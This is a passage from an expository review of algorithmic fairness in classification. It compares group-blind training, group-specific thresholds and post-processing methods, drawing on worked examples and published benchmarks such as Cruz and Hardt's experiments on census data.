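Agarwal and colleagues tested their reduction method against the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues on four datasets: census income data, criminal records used to predict reoffending, American law students' bar exam results, and a Dutch census. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the underlying models and held back a quarter of each dataset for testing. Post-processing left gaps between groups that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its error was "sometimes higher" than the reduction's at a similarly small gap. They report that the reduction beat or matched every rival method, within statistical uncertainty.

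This is modest evidence for the critics of post-processing. Nearly every method removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the methods differed much less in error than in fairness. The comparison also didn't test group-blind decisions, because Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the group label both in training and at decision time to make the comparison fair to post-processing. The reduction therefore made any gains in accuracy while using information that its supporters want to do without.

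### When other features stand in for the group

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the main criticism of group-blind training in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They argue that a model trained with group membership but applied without it can close a gap in selection rates only by using features that correlate with the group. It therefore raises the scores of people who resemble the disadvantaged group and lowers the scores of people who resemble the other one. Some people resemble the group they don't belong to, so their scores are adjusted in the wrong direction.

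Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and five for women. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. They then applied a group-blind training method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, which nearly equalized the hiring rates, with women hired at 105% of the men's rate. It did so partly by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, because their hair was short, and it hired some long-haired men with too little experience.

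Hair length is a deliberately silly feature, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, revealed gender only weakly (a model guessing gender scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance), but group-blind training still relied on them. Among the half of the applicants held back for testing, 43 lost their places under this method, including five women whose records looked typical of men.

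*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that the method favoured applicants in subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman in a male-dominated subfield would therefore be worse off for having chosen it.

Lipton and colleagues argue that explicit group thresholds are the better way to reach the same parity, and they prove it for selection rates. For a fixed number of people accepted from each group, thresholds accept those with the highest probabilities. Any other rule that accepts the same numbers must replace some of them with people from the same group whose probabilities are lower. Replacing a person at 0.8 with one at 0.4 loses 0.8 correct predictions on average. A group-blind rule can therefore be at most as accurate as the thresholds. The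 result holds for any permitted gap in selection rates, and also if the institution requires that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose a positive prediction.

In the admissions data, women's selection rate was 71.4% of men's without any correction. Zafar and colleagues' method raised this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more point. Lipton and colleagues also ran both methods on five public datasets, with sex or marital status as the protected attribute, and set the thresholds to match the accuracy of group-blind training. The percentages below give the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions as a share of the other group's, so 100% is parity.

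| Prediction | No correction | Group-blind training | Group thresholds | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, either correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marketing response | 82% | 102% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Employee leaves | 65% | 69% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Customer leaves | 49% | 84% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

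Thresholds came much closer to parity than Zafar and colleagues' method on four of the five datasets, and both reached it on the marketing data. This is partly because Zafar and colleagues' method only approximates the fairness requirement. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this and base their general claim on the proof.

### What supporters of group-blind training can answer

One answer to Lipton and colleagues' proof is that it compares ideal rules, assuming that the analyst knows everyone's true probability of the outcome given their features and group. They concede that small or unrepresentative samples may make the gain hard to realize. The proof covers equal selection rates and, for exact parity, equal false positive rates, but they say it does not directly apply to equal opportunity.

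A second answer is to keep features like hair length out of the model. This would help with the hiring example, but the admissions data contained nothing so obviously irrelevant. Research interests are reasonable for an admissions office to consider, yet they still stood in for gender. Lipton and colleagues add that group-blind training encourages developers to include features that predict the group but not the outcome, since these make parity easier to reach.

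The strongest reply is that Kamiran and Calders wanted group-blind decisions more than maximum accuracy, and had already accepted that cut-offs by group are the theoretical optimum. On that view, the proof shows how much accuracy is lost by meeting a requirement that the institution has chosen or the law imposes. The harm to short-haired women remains an objection, because the policy is meant to help them.

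### Post-processing without the group label

Post-processing can also meet the requirement. Several recent methods adjust a finished model's scores without knowing the applicant's group, and Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give one for several fairness criteria. The analyst starts with two ordinary models, one that estimates the chance of the outcome and one that estimates the chance that a person with these features belongs to each group. The threshold then moves according to the second estimate. For demographic parity, their general formula works out as

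threshold(x) = ½ + (λ/2) · (P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)),

where x is the person's features and λ is a single number that the analyst tunes on separate data until the gap is small enough. With two equal groups and λ = 0.1, a person who certainly belongs to A faces a threshold of 0.6, and one who certainly belongs to B faces 0.4. Someone with a 75% chance of belonging to A faces 0.55. If the features reveal nothing, the threshold stays at 0.5.

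*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the idea to more than two outcomes and to overlapping groups. The method adds a penalty to each possible prediction, weighted by the person's estimated group memberships, much as the auditor does in the reduction. It keeps the gap small if the group estimates are multicalibrated, meaning correct on average within many overlapping subsets of people. Xian and Zhao report better results than existing post-processing and in-processing methods when the permitted gap is small.

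The loss in accuracy depends on how well the features reveal the group. Suppose the institution in the two-hundred-student example wants equal selection rates and knows each student's score plus one other feature. That feature matches the student's group equally often at every score and gives no further information about graduation. The best accuracy the institution can reach, if it may make some choices at random, is as follows.

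| How often the feature matches the group | Best accuracy with equal selection rates |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50.0% |
| 70% | 60.9% |
| 90% | 65.4% |
| 100% (as good as the group label) | 66.0% |

The single threshold had an accuracy of 70%. Parity lowers that by four points when the institution knows the group and by 20 points, to the accuracy of a coin toss, when it knows only the score. The 20-point loss is extreme because the score and the group are so closely tied in this example. With a good stand-in for the group label, accuracy is less than a point lower than with the label itself.

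The objection of Lipton and colleagues seems to apply to these methods too. With the feature that matches 70% of the time, the best rule rejects every student who scores 0.6 and looks like a member of A. Six of them belong to B and would have passed under the single threshold. The rule also passes six students in A who score 0.4 and look like members of B. Adjusting after training does not help these students, because the rule still relies on a guess about their group.

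Hou and Zhang's theory describes how the accuracy loss grows as the fairness requirement tightens. When the rule can use group membership, the size of the adjustment λ stays below a fixed limit even as the permitted gap approaches zero. When the rule is group-blind, λ can grow in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, and it multiplies both the sampling error and the error in guessing groups. Once the permitted gap is smaller than those errors, every method that guarantees staying within the gap loses substantial accuracy for some populations, however much the analyst knows about the outcome.

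Hou and Zhang's finite-sample fairness guarantee also requires a great deal of data. With the published constants, guaranteeing that true positive rates differ by at most ten points, with a 5% chance of failure, takes about 57 million people with the outcome in each group, even if group membership is guessed without error. They did not look for the smallest constants, and far smaller samples may be enough in practice, but an institution with a few thousand records could not rely on the guarantee.

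## The case that adjusting a good score is optimal

Hardt and colleagues proved that when a score equals the true probability of the outcome and the institution knows each person's group, no other method of achieving equalized odds can do better than post-processing. They also proved that a score close to the true probability gives a result close to the best one. Their method reduces the problem to a graph with two axes, however many features the model uses.

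### Finding the cheapest fair point

The horizontal axis of the graph is the false positive rate and the vertical axis is the true positive rate. Each threshold gives a group one point on it. The two hundred students have these points:

| Scores that get a positive prediction | A: false positive rate, true positive rate | B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 20%, 53% | 3%, 20% |
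| 0.6 and above | 50%, 83% | 17%, 50% |
| 0.4 and above | 80%, 97% | 47%, 80% |
| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins its points, starting from 0% on both axes. A college can reach any place on the line between two points by lottery. If it passes all of A's students with a score of 0.8 and a random half of those with 0.6, A ends up midway between its first two points, at 35% and 68%. If the college decides more cases at random regardless of score, it can also reach any pair of rates in the region between each group's curve and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the prediction is no better than a guess.

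Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie in both regions. The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower. Here A's curve is lower up to a false positive rate of 20%, and B's is lower above 47%. In between, the curves coincide, and the true positive rate stays 33.3 points above the false positive rate.

The last step is to pick the point on that edge with the lowest expected loss. If both kinds of error are equally bad, every point on the shared stretch is equally good, with an accuracy of 66.7%. If the college thinks it twice as bad to wrongly predict that a student will graduate, the best point is the left end of the stretch, at 20% and 53%. A's threshold becomes 0.8, while B's students pass with 0.6 or more, as does one in nine of those with 0.4. If wrongly predicting that a student will drop out is twice as bad, the best point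 is the right end, at 47% and 80%. This is the rule from the earlier table that decides some of A's cases by lottery.

### Why exact equality can require a lottery

Some lotteries arise because scores are coarse. With only four scores, no threshold for A gives the same point as a threshold for B, except the useless ones that pass everyone or no one. A finer score would give each curve more points, so fewer students' results would be decided by lottery.

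A finer score does not help when one group's curve lies above the other's. The model separates future graduates from future dropouts better in the group with the higher curve, so exact equality requires deliberately making worse predictions for that group. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting two thresholds for it. People above both get a positive prediction, people below both get a negative one, and those in between get a positive prediction at random with a fixed probability.

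"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" measures the cost of fairness constraints to a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. It uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers, so equalized odds forced the lender to classify everybody as poorly as the group with the least informative scores.

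| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity reduces performance much less because it requires only equal true positive rates across groups. If the groups' ROC curves have no jumps, one fixed threshold per group is enough, and no decisions need to be randomized.

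The other way to avoid lotteries is to accept a small gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give each group its own point and choose the set of points with the fewest errors overall. Each point must lie in its own group's region, and no two points may differ by more than a permitted gap on either axis. These limits are all linear inequalities, so this is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly. In their illustration, exact equality requires a lottery, but allowing a gap of five percentage points removes the need for one.

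For the two hundred students, thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B avoid a lottery, with a gap of 3.3 points and an accuracy of 67.0%. Allowing a gap of up to five points would raise accuracy to 67.2%, but would again require a small lottery because the scores are so coarse. An institution that dislikes lotteries could keep the 3.3-point gap.

### Why a nearly perfect score is enough

The proof that post-processing is optimal works by replacing one decision rule with another. Suppose a college has the most accurate fair rule possible, and the rule uses everything in a student's record. The college replaces it with a rule that, for each student, draws at random another person from the same group with the same score and gives the student the result that the original rule gives that person.

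If the score is the true probability, the swap changes neither accuracy nor error rates. Two students in the same group with a score of 0.6 both have a 60% chance of graduating, and nothing else in their records helps predict which of them will. Within each group, the new rule therefore passes the same shares of future graduates and future dropouts as the old one. It uses only the score, the group and chance, so it is a derived predictor. The argument works for any criterion that depends only on outcomes, predictions and group membership, including demographic parity and approximate versions of all such criteria.

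Real scores only approximate the true probability, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the extra loss this causes. For each combination of group and outcome, they compare the share of people above a given threshold under the real score with the share under the true probability. The largest difference, over all thresholds and combinations, is d. The loss from correcting the real score is then at most 2√2 · d higher than the loss from the best fair rule. If d is two percentage points, the extra loss is at most 5.7 points.

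In the proof, every point on the ideal curve is within √2 · d of the real curve, because the two differ by at most d on each axis. The best fair point under the true probabilities is therefore close to a point in each group's real region. From these nearby points, Hardt and colleagues construct a single point that lies in both regions and is within 2d of the best fair point. Moving a short distance on the graph changes the loss only slightly, which gives the bound.

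The bound compares a corrected score with the best fair rule, which may perform poorly if the features don't predict the outcome well. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise institutions to look for better features and more data first, and to correct the score when they can't improve these further.

### The lending example with the score kept

In Woodworth and colleagues' lending example, correcting the most accurate yes-or-no classifier produced a rule no better than a coin toss, although a fair rule with a 10% error existed. The original classifier approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which puts the groups at opposite ends of the diagonal on the graph. Neither group's region extends above the diagonal, so their overlap doesn't either.

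The result changes if the lender keeps the probabilities behind the classifier and sets a threshold of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Group | Payment record | Probability of repaying | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.994 | 0.9 | approve |
| A | not clean | 0.679 | 0.9 | reject |
| B | clean | 0.321 | 0.1 | approve |
| B | not clean | 0.006 | 0.1 | reject |

The best fair rule makes these same decisions. The two groups have the same curve, with a corner at a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 90%, but they reach that corner at different thresholds. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching, and when curves match, equalized odds can always be satisfied without a lottery. The lender lost the 40 points of accuracy by discarding the score and keeping only the yes-or-no decision.

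In this example, every decision under the single threshold of 0.5 depended only on group membership. The corrected rule uses a different threshold for each group, so its decisions depend only on the payment record.

This is not always true, and we cannot tell from the scores when it is. Suppose the lender's only feature is wealth, in four bands whose members repay with probabilities 0.994, 0.679, 0.321 and 0.006, regardless of group. Everyone in A is in the top two bands and everyone in B is in the bottom two, in the same numbers as before. The table of outcomes, groups and scores does not change, and neither does the correction. But the lender now rejects people in A who are richer and more likely to repay than people it approves in B.

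Hardt and colleagues prove the general point with a pair of examples like these. No test based only on outcomes, groups and scores can distinguish the two, so deciding which one applies requires knowing what the features mean. They accept that in cases like the wealth example, the correction can amount to "some sort of affirmative action".

### Formulas for the best thresholds

Hardt and colleagues proved that some rule based on score and group is best. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed that for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates, the best rule is a separate threshold for each group. They also remarked that Feldman and colleagues' repair method is optimal only if it is applied to the finished score instead of each feature, a change that would make it post-processing.

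Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, found that the best rule compares the probability of the outcome with a threshold that can vary from person to person. They also found that the accuracy lost depends on how closely a person's chance of the outcome tracks their chance of belonging to a particular group.

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derived explicit thresholds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma shows how to maximize one quantity while limiting another, in this case accuracy and the gap between groups. For someone with probability p of the outcome, predicting positive instead of negative adds 2p − 1 correct predictions on average. It also widens or narrows the gap by some amount. The best rule predicts positive whenever the gain in accuracy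 exceeds t times the change in the gap, where t is the smallest multiplier that keeps the gap within its limit.

For equal opportunity, where A has the higher true positive rate, the thresholds work out as

threshold for A = P(A, Y = 1) / (2 · P(A, Y = 1) − t)

threshold for B = P(B, Y = 1) / (2 · P(B, Y = 1) + t),

where P(A, Y = 1) is the share of the whole population who belong to A and have the outcome. Among the two hundred students, 30% are future graduates in A and 20% are future graduates in B. A price of 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Students with exactly those scores are ties, and a lottery among them can make the true positive rates equal.

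The formula for demographic parity moves each group's threshold away from one half by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. If group B is a tenth of the population and group A is the rest, B's threshold moves nine times as far as A's. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) gives a formula of the same form and extends the approach to more than two outcomes.

Zeng and colleagues then designed three algorithms, one for each stage. Their preprocessing method changes how often each combination of group and outcome appears in the data, their in-processing method changes the penalties for errors, and their post-processing method sets the thresholds directly. All three aim at the same rule, which explains why reweighing the students' records and playing Agarwal and colleagues' training game both in effect shifted the thresholds for A and B apart. When the group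 label is available, the best possible result from intervening earlier is no better than the best from post-processing, so earlier intervention can win in practice only by estimating the ideal rule better from limited data.

### Poor scores for small groups

The theorem's guarantee is weakest where the score is least reliable, which is often for a group with few records. Setting the thresholds also takes data. If a sample contains 50 future graduates from a small group and the model identifies 80% of them, the margin of error on that 80% is about 11 percentage points. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) warn in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* that the estimated limits can become impossible to satisfy in small samples.

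One reply is that a shortage of data also limits a model trained to be fair, and such a model can fit noise in more ways than a few thresholds can. Cruz and Hardt suggest that for tables of records, rather than images or text, standard methods such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) already produce scores close to the true probabilities.

Hardt and colleagues reply instead that equalized odds shifts the burden of a bad score from borrowers to the lender. Under a rule that maximizes profit, a lender may not find it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and the group's good borrowers lose loans. Equalized odds makes the lender's results only as good as its predictions for the worst-predicted group, so the lender has a reason to improve those predictions. This only helps if the institution can improve them. A college that buys its model and cannot change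 it would get worse results with no way to fix the predictions.

### Decisions by lottery

A lottery openly violates the basic idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. The rule that equalizes error rates exactly for the two hundred students rejects a few of A's students with a score of 0.6 at random, so an adviser could not explain to them why they were turned down. When one group's curve lies above the other's, the lottery also worsens predictions for the better-predicted group without improving them for anyone else.

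Institutions can limit the harm lotteries cause. When Hardt and colleagues applied lotteries to credit scores, they chose the range of scores containing the fewest people. Requiring only equal opportunity, or allowing a small gap between groups, often removes the need for lotteries.

The objection also applies to methods other than post-processing. Zeng and colleagues show that when many people share the same probability, even the best possible rule may have to randomize. A training method that requires exact equality would then have the same problem, and Agarwal and colleagues' method randomizes over whole classifiers. The objection is therefore much stronger against exact equalized odds than against post-processing itself.

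### Knowing each person's group

Setting group-specific thresholds requires only totals for each group, and Hardt and colleagues note that an institution could compute these without exposing individual records. But the institution must know each applicant's group to apply the thresholds, and many institutions cannot or will not ask for it.

The theory also covers decisions made without the group label. Menon and Williamson, and Zeng and colleagues, both derive thresholds adjusted by a guess about the person's group, like those of Hou and Zhang. Losing the label therefore lowers the best attainable accuracy for every method and gives no advantage to methods that act during training.

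### Predictions that are equally reliable

Predictive parity is the hardest criterion for post-processing to meet. In its full form, it requires both positive and negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, proved that no general method can turn group-calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy it. In their counterexample, everyone in a group has the same score, equal to the group's overall rate. If everyone in A scores 0.6 and everyone in B scores 0.4, 60% of positive predictions are right in A and 40% in B, however the college picks the students.

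That counterexample weakens the case less than it seems to. If those scores are the true probabilities, there is nothing more to learn from the features, and no method could do better. If the scores are only correct on average, a better model might help, and the fault lies in the score. Canetti and colleagues also show that when both groups have the same set of possible scores, separate thresholds can equalize the reliability of positive predictions or of negative ones, though not always both.

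Benger and Ligett found the most accurate rule that satisfies both requirements, whenever one exists, for any finite set of group-calibrated scores. They use a different graph, which plots the share of positive predictions that are right against the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and again look for a point in both groups' regions.

For the two hundred students, one of the two best rules that satisfy predictive parity keeps the threshold of 0.5 for A. In B, it passes the students with a score of 0.8 and three in eight of those with 0.6. Positive predictions are then right 71% of the time in both groups and negative ones 67% of the time, and overall accuracy is 68.75%. But the number of B's students who pass falls from 30 to between 17 and 18, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 33 points to 52. The correction for equalized odds moves B's threshold in the opposite direction.

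Jiang and Dobriban use the same regions of error rates as Hardt and colleagues to find a compromise that limits several gaps at once. They allowed gaps of up to five points in selection rates, in true and false positive rates, and in the reliability of positive predictions. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on records from COMPAS, a score American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, and from 79% to 69% on census data about income. The gap in reliability still averaged seven points.

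Most of that loss seems unavoidable with the underlying score, because even a benchmark that set its rule using the test data, which no real institution could do, reached only 62% and 69%. Besides shifting thresholds, the method overrode about 6% of decisions at random in the COMPAS data and 3% in the income data. Jiang and Dobriban acknowledge that these random overrides may affect anyone, and suggest that future work restrict them to part of the population.

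Canetti and colleagues propose handing some people over to another process, such as a human reviewer, so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. A single threshold then gives the remaining people in both groups equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. For the two hundred students, this would mean handing over 40 from each group, including 30 of the 40 in A with the highest score and 30 of the 40 in B with the lowest. The equality holds only among the 120 students who remain. They point out that it guarantees nothing about the whole process, which depends on how well the reviewers decide the other 80 cases.

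## What experiments comparing the methods found

In theory, post-processing can be the best possible method or can fail badly, depending on how good the model's scores are. Experiments are needed to show which is closer to the truth for real data, but until recently they could not, because many left post-processing out and others compared it with alternatives on unequal terms.

### Early comparisons

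Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and colleagues published one of the first broad benchmarks, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, in 2019. It covered seven fairness measures but tested only one preprocessing method and three in-processing methods, according to *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024). Four of the seven earlier benchmarks that *ABCFair* lists included no post-processing method.

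One of those four, *FFB* (2023), tested six in-processing methods. It also explains that results from different papers are hard to combine because researchers prepare and split the same data differently, and even minor variations in these steps can noticeably change a method's performance. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found another cause of inconsistency. Their results suggest that fairness methods often looked erratic in earlier studies because researchers had not tuned the models' settings, such as the number of trees in a forest.

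In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, including post-processing, on eight prediction tasks. They used five datasets of between 1,000 and 45,222 records. The methods significantly lowered performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in 46%. In 25% of cases they made both worse. No method or stage of intervention had the best trade-off between fairness and performance in every case, and the most successful method outperformed the others in only 30% of cases.

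Seven of the 17 methods in the study were versions of three post-processing techniques, all from IBM's AIF360 toolkit. The study may understate what post-processing can do, because AIF360's version of Hardt and colleagues' method randomly changes some of a model's yes-or-no predictions instead of setting thresholds on the scores. Woodworth and colleagues' lending example shows how much accuracy this can lose. Cruz and Hardt add that popular software packages offered no efficient way to allow a small gap between groups instead of requiring exact equality.

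### Unequal models and unequal gaps

Cruz and Hardt designed their experiment to remove two errors that they think distorted earlier comparisons. One is that the methods often start from different underlying models. If boosted trees trained to be fair beat a logistic regression that uses group-specific thresholds, for example, the reason may be that boosted trees predict better than logistic regression with or without a fairness requirement.

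The other error is comparing methods that leave different gaps between groups. Researchers usually apply post-processing to reach exact equality, because a simple algorithm exists for that case, while most rival methods leave a small gap. Among the two hundred students, a rival that left a gap of 3.3 points could reach 67.0% accuracy and look better than exact post-processing, which reaches 66.7%. But group-specific thresholds also reach 67.0% when they leave the same gap.

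Cruz and Hardt introduced a step called unprocessing to compare methods whose underlying models differ. The analyst takes a model trained to be fair and picks the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap between groups. This undoes the fairness adjustment and shows how accurate the model's scores are without it. The analyst can then post-process the same scores to any permitted gap and compare the two methods on the same model.

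For example, a model trained on the reweighed records of the two hundred students, with group membership as an input, made the same decisions as thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B on the first model's scores. Its accuracy was 67.0%. Keeping A's threshold on the new scores at 0.5 and raising B's to 0.6 restores the original decisions and their 70% accuracy. The two models' scores therefore contain the same information, and reweighing only moved the cut-offs.

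The methods left gaps of different sizes, so Cruz and Hardt used their linear program to compare post-processing with each other method at the gap that method left.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt took five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. They ran each task twice, once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest, white and Black people. An eleventh test used 49,075 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year.

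Each test compared post-processing with 20 other approaches. Four were ordinary models (boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression). The other 16 paired these models with fairness methods, eight with preprocessing and eight with in-processing. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each approach with randomly chosen settings, which made 1,000 models per test and 11,000 in all. Post-processing has no such settings to tune, so the search could only help the other approaches.

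They trained the models on 60% of each census dataset and kept 20% for choosing among them and 20% for the final test. They unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then calculated the best thresholds for this model at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point. Finally, they compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

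In all 11 tests, setting thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every size of gap between groups, within the margin of error. The methods it was compared with included Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, which had sometimes done better than post-processing in their own tests. Among the other methods, in-processing did better than preprocessing. One preprocessing method, which re-encodes the data to hide group membership, reached small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

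Thresholds were also much faster to compute. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while the reduction took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

### The models behind the best scores

In three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method.

| Census task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
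|---|---|---|
| Household income | 1.6 million | ordinary boosted trees |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | ordinary boosted trees |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | boosted trees with preprocessing |
| Employment | 2.3 million | boosted trees with preprocessing |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | boosted trees with in-processing |

This complicates the result because an institution that trained only ordinary models might have started from slightly less accurate scores in those three tasks. Cruz and Hardt reply that a fairness method can rank first after unprocessing only if it produced more accurate scores to begin with. They suggest that extra computing time may explain the advantage, and cite research in which fairness requirements helped models learn from data with mislabelled outcomes.

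On either reading, the last step is to set thresholds by group, so the experiment supports training the most accurate model by any available means and then correcting it. Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure also ended with a correction, but here the first step doesn't have to aim at fairness.

Wei and Niethammer (2021) give one reason why training for fairness can miss good trade-offs in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*. Most such methods minimize error plus a penalty λ times the unfairness, and this can skip models that an institution would want. Suppose three models are available:

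| Model | Error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0 points |
| 2 | 33% | 10 points |
| 3 | 30% | 20 points |

An institution that permits a gap of 10 points would choose model 2 over model 1, but no value of λ selects model 2. With λ = 0.2, models 1 and 3 both total 34 and model 2 totals 35. A larger λ favours model 1 and a smaller one favours model 3. Wei and Niethammer propose another way of combining the two goals that can find any model on the frontier. A lottery between models 1 and 3 would also solve the problem, with an error of 32% and a gap of at most 10 points. Cruz and Hardt's linear program avoids the difficulty because it sets the permitted gap directly.

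### How far the result reaches

The tests with two racial groups are less informative than those with four because there was often little to correct. With two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and below one point in two of them. On the income task, the gap was 16 points with two groups and 38 with four. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the five tests with four groups and the medical survey.

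Hardt had helped invent the post-processing method that performed best, but he and Cruz have published their code and detailed results so that others can check them. They tested five fairness methods, so an untested method could still do better. They note that researchers have proposed far more methods than have usable code. They found no real example of the failure that Woodworth and colleagues proved possible, but they don't claim it never occurs.

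The result is also limited to equalized odds and tabular data, since Cruz and Hardt didn't test other criteria, such as predictive parity, or other kinds of data, such as images and text. Their thresholds depended on each person's group at the moment of decision, so the experiment doesn't show how post-processing compares when the institution can't use group membership.

### Newer benchmarks

*ABCFair*, by Defrance and colleagues, separately tests Cruz and Hardt's software. It compares Cruz and Hardt's thresholds with four preprocessing methods and five in-processing methods, using neural networks as the underlying models. For each method, it reports the best performance within a fixed gap, which removes the error of comparing methods with unequal gaps. It does not unprocess the models, so differences between them can still affect the ranking.

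Thresholds did very well when the output was a yes or no. On the health insurance task, the uncorrected network was 78.8% accurate. Defrance and colleagues limited how far any group's rate of positive predictions could differ from the overall rate, checking sex, age and race separately. With a limit of one tenth of the overall rate, only thresholds (77.5% accuracy) and Agarwal and colleagues' reduction (49.6%) qualified. With a limit of three tenths, the same two qualified, with accuracies of 78.3% and 72.3%. The reduction probably started from a weaker model, because its accuracy stayed at 72.3% even under the loosest limit, where most other methods lost almost no accuracy.

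Thresholds performed much worse than an in-processing method when Defrance and colleagues evaluated the output as a score. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, counting ties as half. The uncorrected network had an AUROC of 81.2%. Thresholds lowered it to between 68% and 70%, while the in-processing method, which the same three researchers had developed, kept it at 81.2% under every limit.

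The loss comes from turning scores into yes-or-no predictions, which leaves everyone who passes tied. The two hundred students show the same effect before any fairness correction. Within each group, their scores have an AUROC of 72.5%, while the yes-or-no predictions from a threshold of 0.5 have an AUROC of 66.7%. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the thresholds as decisions, but it does show that an institution that wants to give a human decision-maker a fair score needs a method that adjusts the scores themselves, not thresholds.

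In *ABCFair*, the four preprocessing methods struggled to reach very small gaps even at their strongest settings. In the tests with more than two groups, one method reached them but lowered the AUROC to 63%.

Other recent work has compared fewer methods. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that two in-processing methods, one of them Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, had better trade-offs than the preprocessing method it proposed, but it did not test post-processing. *BiasGuard* (2025) compared three post-processing methods, including one based on thresholds. The threshold method lowered accuracy by 0.63%, while *BiasGuard*'s own method lowered it by 0.09% and left smaller gaps. This comparison shows that some post-processing methods are better than others, but it did not include preprocessing or in-processing methods.

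Despite these results, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 review, repeats the older view that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off because it optimizes accuracy and fairness at the same time. That would help if the finished scores had lost information that a fair rule needs, but in Cruz and Hardt's data they apparently had not.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

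All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be unfair. Defrance and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 856 school students that includes both how the students actually did and what people had guessed about them. They trained models on the guesses, as an institution with biased records would, and then measured accuracy against both sets of labels.

Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The ranking of methods also reversed, and those with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. A benchmark with biased labels can therefore favour the wrong method. The dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues call for more data of this kind. They consider the census outcomes free of this particular bias, so the finding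 doesn't undermine Cruz and Hardt's result much.

Supporters of preprocessing can cite *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), which rewrote simulated data to approximate a fairer world and then trained ordinary models on it. Gaps of up to 22 points in selection rates and false positive rates nearly disappeared, even though the training included no fairness requirement. But the result depends on whether the rewritten data describe the right world, which an analyst can check in a simulation but not in most real records. Thresholds that equalize error rates don't avoid this problem, because the analyst sets them using the same biased outcomes.

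### Choosing a limited number of people

Many public programmes have a fixed number of places, meant for the people most in need. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied post-processing in this setting in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three of their four problems came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers raise money for their classrooms.

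| Problem | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | a jail booking within a year | 500 | racial and ethnic groups |
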